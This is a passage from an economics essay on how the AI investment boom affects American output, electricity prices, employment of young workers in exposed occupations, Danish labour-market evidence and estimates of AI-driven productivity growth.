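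American consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, rose in every quarter of 2025. The amounts are also much smaller, relative to the economy, than in Ricardo's example. Consumption is about two-thirds of American GDP, so if the whole $505 billion had come out of it, people would have consumed a little over 2% less.

AI investment has more plausibly reduced investment in housing, which fell in the first three quarters of 2025, as did total business spending on buildings. Data centres compete with both for electricians, building materials and loans. AI investment may have made these declines worse, but it did not start them. Mortgage rates had been above 6% since late 2022, because the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to bring down inflation, and a wave of subsidised factory building was coming to an end.

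The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Excluding this investment, GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1%. Furman pointed out that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other industries would have grown more. He roughly guessed that this might have made up about half of the lost growth. Many people's conclusion that only AI was keeping the country out of a recession did not account for this offset.

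That guess implies a good deal of crowding out, because if other industries would have replaced half of the growth, about half of the investment came at their expense. But it is only a guess, and output was still higher with the boom than without it.

The calculation also leaves out imports. Americans buy most of their advanced chips from Taiwan and many servers from Mexico, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. The boom therefore added less to American output than the amount invested. For the same reason, it took fewer American workers away from other production. Importing machines limits the harm to workers, much as importing food would have done in Ricardo's example, as long as foreigners are willing to be paid later.

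The large technology companies have paid for most of their data centres out of their own earnings. Senior thought this kind of financing spared workers, since the owners bear the expense first, in this case through lower dividends and fewer share buybacks. Borrowing has become more important since 2025. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds that September, and Meta sold $30 billion in October. Meta also set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to pay for a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. When these companies borrow, they compete with home buyers and smaller firms for the same savings. If that raised interest rates, those other borrowers would bear part of the cost.

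Computer memory is the closest example of what Ricardo described, building machines instead of consumer goods. In December 2025 the chip maker Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply more to data centres. Factories that could make parts for home computers now make parts for AI, and people pay more for the remaining memory. However, memory is a tiny part of what households buy.

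### Competing with households for electricity

Data centres need electricity for as long as they run, much as Ricardo's horses needed food. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi et al., 2024) estimated that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

The clearest effect on prices is in the region served by PJM, which manages the power grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available at times of high demand. The auction price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent monitor, calculated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion total cost. The data centres' share is equivalent to about $140 per person in the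 region for the year, although businesses pay part of it directly.

However, *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser and colleagues, 2025) found that prices tended to rise less in American states where demand grew more between 2019 and 2024. Much of an electricity bill pays for wires and power stations that already exist, and a large new customer shares that cost.

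Both findings can be right, because a new data centre lowers other people's bills while the grid has spare capacity and raises them once it does not. The state comparison mostly covers years with spare capacity, so it is a poor guide to what happens when data centres grow faster than anyone can build power stations.

The effect on real wages is still modest. Electricity makes up about 2.5% of the consumer price index, so a 10% increase in its price lowers real pay by about 0.25%. Household electricity prices rose by about 5% in 2025, and only part of that was due to data centres. The loss in real pay is far smaller than in the land example, where workers needed land for everything they produced and lost a sixth of their pay.

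### Young workers in exposed jobs

National averages could hide large losses among the people whose work AI does best. The most discussed evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow employment by age in occupations ranked by how much of the work AI models could do.

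Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6%, while employment of older people in the same occupations rose by 6–9%. Employment of young software developers fell the most, to nearly 20% below its late 2022 peak. Young people lost jobs mainly in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them, and their employment did not fall in this way where people used it to learn or to improve their own work.

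Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether employment fell because the firms that hire such people were in trouble. They compared exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs still fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, or by 16% in a revised version of the paper that November. The pattern remained when they left out technology companies.

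Pay hardly changed, so employers seem to have responded by hiring fewer people and not by paying them less.

Critics have focused on the timing of the decline, which began around the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared and hardly any firm had reorganised its work around it. Interest rates had risen sharply that year, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. A change in tax law had also made software developers more expensive to employ, because firms had to spread the deduction for their pay over several years. The comparison within firms accounts for some of these factors, but not all. A firm that expects slow growth may stop hiring junior programmers while it keeps hiring junior sales staff, whether or not it uses AI.

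In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tried to observe AI use more directly, using the employment histories of 62 million people at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build AI into its work. From 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment continued to grow. The fall came mostly from slower hiring rather than dismissals. This fits the idea that AI takes over junior tasks first, but adopters may also be the firms that overhired in 2021.

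A fall in hiring is easy to miss in the most closely watched statistics. New claims for unemployment benefit were at their lowest for decades in early December 2026, according to a headline in International Business Times. That is strong evidence against mass layoffs. But graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim, so the figure includes few of them.

Even if AI caused the whole effect, the loss in national employment would be small. People aged 22 to 25 are about 8% of American workers. If a fifth of them were in the most exposed occupations and 16% of those jobs had disappeared without anyone finding other work, total employment would be about 0.26% lower. The true loss is probably smaller, since many of these people have presumably taken other jobs. The studies cannot measure that loss because they estimate only how one group did relative to another, as do the comparisons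 of towns with and without robots.

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) looked at the whole labour market instead. It compared how quickly the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed when computers and the internet were spreading. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in those periods, and some of the acceleration had begun before ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence against a general upheaval by mid-2025, but a loss of 0.26% of jobs would be too small to stand out.

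### Denmark

The most careful evidence that AI has had little effect comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared chatbot users with similar non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, before and after chatbots arrived.

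Neither comparison showed any effect on earnings or hours in any occupation. The first version ruled out an average effect larger than 1%, and a later version ruled out one larger than 2% after two years. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people fairly easily, so strict employment law is unlikely to explain the lack of effect.

Humlum and Vestergaard's explanation is that users saved only about 3% of their working time and received only 3–7% of the value of that time as higher pay. Together these figures imply a rise in earnings of 0.1–0.2%, far too small to detect. Employers also have little reason to dismiss anyone if AI saves so little time.

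The Danish and American results are more compatible than they seem. The Danish results mainly describe people who already had jobs, whereas the American losses are among people looking for their first job. If a group makes up a few per cent of an occupation, a 16% fall in its jobs changes the occupation's total by less than 1%, which is within the Danish margin of error.

The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used AI by asking a chatbot questions. Models can now carry out long tasks on their own, which is much closer to replacing a worker. The Danish study, though strong evidence about chatbots, is therefore weak evidence about these newer systems. The evidence on them comes mainly from the national figures, in which hours worked were still rising slowly in mid-2026.

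### How much AI saves

The size of the saving matters because machines that are barely worth installing are the most likely to lower output. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) made a low and very influential estimate of AI's effect on productivity. It assumed that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy, and that within ten years firms would profit from using it for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. Early experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by 27% on average, which lowers the total cost of a task by about 14% because labour is only part of it. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives an increase in total factor productivity of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

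The method is reasonable, but each of the numbers is open to question. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with what they considered better readings of the evidence and got a central estimate of 0.68 percentage points a *year*, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Their estimates range from 0.07 points, roughly the same as his, to 1.24, which would raise living standards substantially within a generation.

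Later estimates use data on what people do with AI. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude estimate how long 100,000 real tasks would have taken without AI. In *Estimating AI Productivity Gains* (2025), Tamkin and McCrory reported an average time saving of about 80%, and calculated that if everyone used such models, American labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster for a decade. Anthropic later reduced this to about 1 point to allow for tasks that the model fails. The company has an interest in a high number, and the estimate leaves out time spent checking the results. But it is based on models from 2025, and those of late 2026 are more capable.

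National statistics do not yet show gains of this size. If AI were adding 1.8 percentage points to the 1.5% growth rate of the previous business cycle, productivity would be growing by 3.3% a year. It grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Even if AI caused the whole increase, it added only 0.6 points. Most firms have not yet reorganised their work around AI, so these figures are a poor guide to its eventual effect.

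Acemoglu's low estimate would be the worrying one for Ricardo's question. With a worker rent of 35%, a typical case of automation raises output only if it saves more than 26% of the wage, so the 27% saving in the early experiments is barely enough. The 35% comes from jobs automated between 1980 and 2016, and may not apply to junior programmers or customer service staff. An 80% saving would raise output in nearly all the examples in which workers keep working, but it might not raise wages. In the task-based example with fixed capital, raising wages takes a saving of about 81%.
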